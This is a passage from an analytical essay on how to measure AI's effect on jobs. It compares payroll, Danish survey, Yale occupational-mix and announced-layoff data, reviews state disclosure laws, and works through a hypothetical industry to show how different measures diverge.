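An earlier version of the study, with data to July 2025, reported a gap of 13 per cent, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the newer, simpler method, the gap was already 15 per cent that month, so part of the 6-point difference between the two versions comes from the change in method. Either method is legitimate, but a trend has to be measured with the same one throughout.

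Most of the gap came from young people whom employers did not hire. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to lose or leave their jobs. As in English bootmaking, these occupations are shrinking because fewer young people enter them. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, but total employment in this age group fell by 1.9 per cent.

Over a longer panel of firms, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, but AI may not be the cause. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and demand for young graduates could have weakened for other reasons. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of 1. This adjustment might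 remove the effect of those other causes, or it might remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education. Some of the differences between exposed and other occupations also predate ChatGPT.

The way people use AI provides better evidence of its role. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it for help. Remote work and higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

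The sample has some of the same gaps as the historical counts. It includes only full-time employees, so if a magazine stops buying articles from freelancers, the data show no loss. If the magazine replaces a full-time junior writer with a freelancer, the data show a loss even though somebody still does the work. The main sample also includes only firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. Like a study of surviving factories, it misses firms that closed, perhaps because a competitor used AI better. It also misses new firms. The gap is smaller in national surveys.

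The study also compares age groups rather than following the same people over time. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had aged out of that group by June 2026. The headcount doesn't show what happened to those who would once have become junior programmers. Some may have found other work they liked just as well, some may have stayed at university, and others may be living with their parents and looking for a job.

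### Danish workers and their employers

Denmark has much better records of individuals. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including teachers, journalists, office clerks and software developers. The national statistics office linked their answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. The latest survey, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the chatbots appeared.

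By December 2024, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to average earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. But where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average for all users.

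Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But employers who encouraged chatbot use had not cut their hiring of young workers relative to other employers. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms introduce AI and then stop hiring juniors.

The evidence is weaker on whether AI reduced young people's employment in some other way. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, so the workplaces used for comparison had some AI use too. Firms might also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. If AI makes translation cheaper, every translation agency may have to cut its prices and its hiring, including those that don't use AI. Comparing agencies that use it with those that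 don't would then show no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention several of these difficulties, which would also apply to a study that compared mechanised factories with their rivals.

### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for disruption across the whole American workforce. Its researchers tracked the share of workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability, as they report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. According to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, which summarises a Fortune article, an update in early 2026 reached the same conclusion and also found that people from highly exposed jobs were not spending longer unemployed.

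Economists often measure change in the mix of occupations by the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If clerks fall from 30 to 25 per cent of the workforce and nurses rise from 10 to 15 per cent, the change is 5 per cent. The method allows comparisons with earlier technologies. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the mix is changing about as fast as it did when computers and the internet spread.

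A measure of the whole workforce can easily miss a large loss in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among these exposed young workers is about 1 per cent of total employment. If employers filled the junior posts with older workers in the same occupation, the occupational mix would not change. The Yale result and the payroll result can therefore both be right.

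The Yale measure is good evidence against claims that AI had transformed the whole job market by early 2026, but it could miss the ruin of a group as small as the handloom weavers.

### Announced layoffs

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the figures that news reports quote most often, adding up the job cuts that American employers announce and recording the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321 cuts. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28 per cent, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures.

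| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts that employers attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other announced cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% | +16 points |

People can cite the first row to argue that AI is destroying jobs, or the third to argue the opposite. AI's share of job cuts rose partly because cuts attributed to other causes halved, with most of that drop in government, retail and warehousing.

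The Challenger figures count planned job cuts, not jobs already lost. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) wrongly states that employers "shed 75,321 jobs over last month". Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and it could do so partly by not replacing people who leave. CME Group (2026) warns readers to treat the figures with caution for this reason. Announcements also cover only a small share of layoffs, since American employers ordinarily dismiss well over a million people a month.

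The monthly AI figures swing too widely to track changes in how companies work. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies can produce such a jump by announcing cuts in the same month. Companies also choose how to explain their cuts. Some may tell investors that they are adopting AI rather than that sales are poor, a practice known as "AI washing", while others may avoid mentioning AI. Early in 2026, Amazon cut 16,000 jobs during a major push into AI but said that it was reducing bureaucracy.

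### Laws that would make employers report

Lawmakers have started to ask employers directly about AI's effect on jobs. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that policymakers lacked reliable data on AI's part in layoffs, hiring freezes and the permanent loss of occupations. Most of the new rules add a question about AI to the notices that employers must already file before a mass layoff, known as WARN notices after the federal law that introduced them.

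New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. A year later, no employer had cited AI in a notice (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Employers across the country publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, and at least some of these were very likely in New York. An employment lawyer told Giella that the rule lacked clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October 2026.

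California's SB 951 takes effect in July 2027. An employer that orders a mass layoff caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation will have to list the job functions it is automating. The state will publish the totals every quarter. But Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* explains that the notice rules apply only to employers with at least 75 staff, and generally only when they lay off 50 or more people within 30 days, or close or move a site. A company could therefore dismiss 40 people every two months without having to file a notice.

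Earlier drafts of SB 951 would also have made employers report when they stopped hiring because of AI. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which reproduces the successive summaries of the bill, shows that legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. If the payroll study is right, they removed the part most likely to detect AI's effect, since the decline in young workers' employment has come through reduced hiring. The law does require the state to produce a single report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

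New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies to estimate each year how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many had their hours changed (Thompson Coburn, *New York Legislature passes AI workforce impact disclosure bill*). They would also have to report posts they left unfilled (林, 2026, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*). After 90 days to comply, businesses that did not report could be fined up to $500 a day.

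National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) says the bill would create the first such requirement in the country if Governor Kathy Hochul signs it. Hochul had not signed it by 4 September, when a local news site published *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Giella's December account of state rules mentions only New York's older question on layoff notices.

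Congress has not passed a national rule. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect figures on AI-related layoffs from companies and federal agencies and publish them.

New York's bill is the best of these designs because it covers hours and unfilled posts as well as layoffs. It would still depend on employers' estimates of what AI caused, and a report on a company's jobs doesn't show what happened to the people who left.

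### One industry with six results

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people on equal pay and then adopts AI. Of these workers, 400 stay at full pay, 350 find work in other industries at 80 per cent of their former pay, and 250 have no work. The industry also hires 800 newcomers at 75 per cent of the old pay. If a worker's old pay counts as 1, then

industry wage bill = (400 × 1) + (800 × 0.75) = 1,000

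average earnings of the original workers = [(400 × 1) + (350 × 0.8) + (250 × 0)] ÷ 1,000 = 0.68

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry headcount | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Industry wage bill | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Average pay per job in the industry | 1.00 | 0.83 | −17% |
| Original workers with any job | 1,000 | 750 | −25% |
| Average pay of original workers who have jobs | 1.00 | 0.91 | −9% |
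| Average earnings of all original workers | 1.00 | 0.68 | −32% |

All six results are correct. A trade association could report that AI created 200 jobs, a union that it cost workers a third of their earnings, and a treasury that the wage bill had not changed. The 9 per cent fall would most mislead anyone who wants to know how the original workers fared, because it leaves out the 250 who lost the most.

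The newcomers matter too. Suppose half of them had no job before, and the other half earned 60 per cent of the industry's old pay. The newcomers' combined earnings rise from 240 to 600, a gain of 360, while the original workers lose 320. If nobody else is affected, total employment rises by 150. On these assumptions, AI has increased both jobs and earnings overall but has also seriously harmed several hundred people. A good report would include both results.

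### Who belongs in the starting count

Most of the historical errors in the cotton figures began with the starting count, and no current measure has a complete one.

| Requirement | Payroll study | Danish study | Yale tracking | Announced layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts freelancers and foreign contractors | Neither | Neither | Freelancers only | Neither |
| Follows the same people over time | No | Yes | No | No |
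| Covers pay, hours and job quality | Base pay | Pay, hours and tasks | No | No |
| Has a comparison group | Yes | Yes | Earlier periods | No |
| Gives results at several dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the imaginary industry had also bought work from 500 freelancers and foreign contractors, who each averaged half a full-time job, and that AI now does all of that work. With them included, the headcount fell by 20 per cent, from 1,500 to 1,200, instead of rising by 20 per cent. Measured in full-time equivalents, it fell by 4 per cent, from 1,250 to 1,200. Both numbers are needed, for the same reason that it matters whether the 700,000 hand spinners were people or full-time equivalents.

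Statisticians can collect some of this now. American companies already report most payments to domestic freelancers to the tax authorities, so a statistics agency could use those records to count them. Companies generally don't have to report payments to contractors who live and work abroad. A survey could ask large companies how much they spend on contract work in each country, and researchers in those countries could follow a sample of the contractors. This would be less complete than the domestic count, but without it an American study would miss a call-centre worker in Manila who loses a contract because a company in Chicago uses AI instead.

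Somebody has to do this soon. Historians can estimate how many women spun yarn because they know roughly how much fibre Britain used, but nobody will be able to work out in the same way how many people wrote product descriptions for a living in 2022.

The date of the starting count matters too. November 2022 is a natural choice because ChatGPT was released that month, but the pandemic had recently disrupted hiring. An average over several earlier years would be less sensitive to one unusual month. Whatever date researchers choose, they should show whether moving it by a year changes the result.

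### Following people and finding a fair comparison

A study should follow everyone in the starting count, including those who change occupation, move away or stop working. Linked census records let researchers do this for telephone operators, but only decades later. Denmark can do it within a year or two. In the United States, employers report each worker's earnings every quarter for unemployment insurance, which lets researchers follow people between jobs. Most states don't collect occupation or hours in these reports. Adding both would probably help research on AI more than adding another question to layoff notices.

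Studies of AI's effect on an occupation should also follow people who have not yet entered it. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a study of existing workers will find little harm. Researchers could compare the work and earnings of everyone who finished a computing or journalism course in a given year with those of earlier graduates and of people who studied subjects less exposed to AI.

Studies should report results for towns and regions as well as the country, because AI could eliminate support jobs in one city and add data centre jobs in another, much as spinning moved from Suffolk to Lancashire.

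Pay and hours are fairly easy to record, and pay comparisons depend on hours. In the imaginary industry, if newcomers work 48 hours a week instead of 40, their weekly pay is 25 per cent below the old level but their hourly pay is 37.5 per cent below it. Conditions and skill require surveys, and Schneider's historical job quality indicators offer a starting list. For AI, researchers should also ask who sets the pace of work, whether software monitors it, and how long a new worker needs to learn the job. Learning time is a better test of deskilling than years of schooling because it includes what people learn at work.

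Any claim about AI's effect also needs a comparison group. Suppose employment among similar workers elsewhere falls by 5 per cent over the same period, while their average earnings rise by 3 per cent. The estimated effect on the original 1,000 is then a 20-point fall in employment and a 35-point fall in earnings, instead of the 25 and 32 in the table. The best comparisons use a change that reaches similar people at different times, such as AT&T's conversion of one city after another. Companies that introduce an AI tool office by office could let researchers make the same kind of comparison. Researchers should also report the industry total, in case the offices or firms with AI grew at the expense of the rest.

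Finally, researchers should publish results for the same people after one, five and ten years. If 150 of the 250 jobless workers later find work at 60 per cent of their old pay, the fall in employment shrinks from 25 to 10 per cent, but the fall in earnings shrinks only from 32 to 23 per cent. The monthly dashboard in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) is useful for spotting a change quickly, but it can't show this partial recovery because it tracks groups by age and exposure.

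### Costs and limits

Good measurement takes time. The American payroll study appeared about two months after its data ended, and the Danish study fifteen months after. Their results could differ partly because the Danish data stop in December 2024. A government that waits for complete records may learn about a loss too late to help, so it needs quick, rough measures as well as slow, careful ones. It should check the rough measures against the careful ones when the better data arrive.

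Surveys also miss people who don't respond. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to each survey and got 25,000 responses to the latest, or about 22 per cent. Suppose half of the imaginary industry's original workers who have jobs answer a survey, but only a quarter of the jobless do. The researchers would hear from 375 people with jobs and about 62 without, and put the jobless share at 14 per cent instead of 25. Government registers reduce this problem for earnings and employment because they cover people who don't answer, but they can't correct for it in questions about stress or skill.

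Linking pay, health, occupation and AI use also creates a file that could harm people if it leaked or if an employer saw it. Denmark replaces personal identity numbers with codes before researchers see the data. Even published tables can identify someone, for example if a small town has three translators and one lost all her income. Statistics offices therefore suppress results for small groups, which are often the results local researchers most need. Researchers can combine several towns or years, but the combined figure may hide the worst losses.

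Employers' answers on a form cannot establish which job losses AI caused. A company may lose customers, buy AI software and dismiss 100 people in the same year, and its managers may not know how many they would have kept without the software. California's phrase "in substantial part" leaves the managers to judge whether AI's role was large enough to report. Their answers are still worth collecting because they can show which tasks companies are automating. Estimating how many jobs were lost to AI requires comparing similar workers, firms or places, and even good comparisons will leave a range of possible answers.

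Publishing more measures creates a risk that readers will pick the one they like. If AI had no effect and researchers tested 20 unrelated indicators at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one looked statistically significant. A single combined score would not solve this, for the same reasons Schneider decided against one.

Statistics agencies could help by choosing a few main measures before seeing the results and always publishing them in one table. For the imaginary industry, these could be headcount, the original workers' employment and earnings, and the newcomers' earnings compared with what they earned before. Agencies should keep the same definitions from year to year, and if they have to change one, publish the old and new versions side by side. If a newspaper printed only the 20 per cent rise, readers could still find the 32 per cent fall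 in the agency's table.
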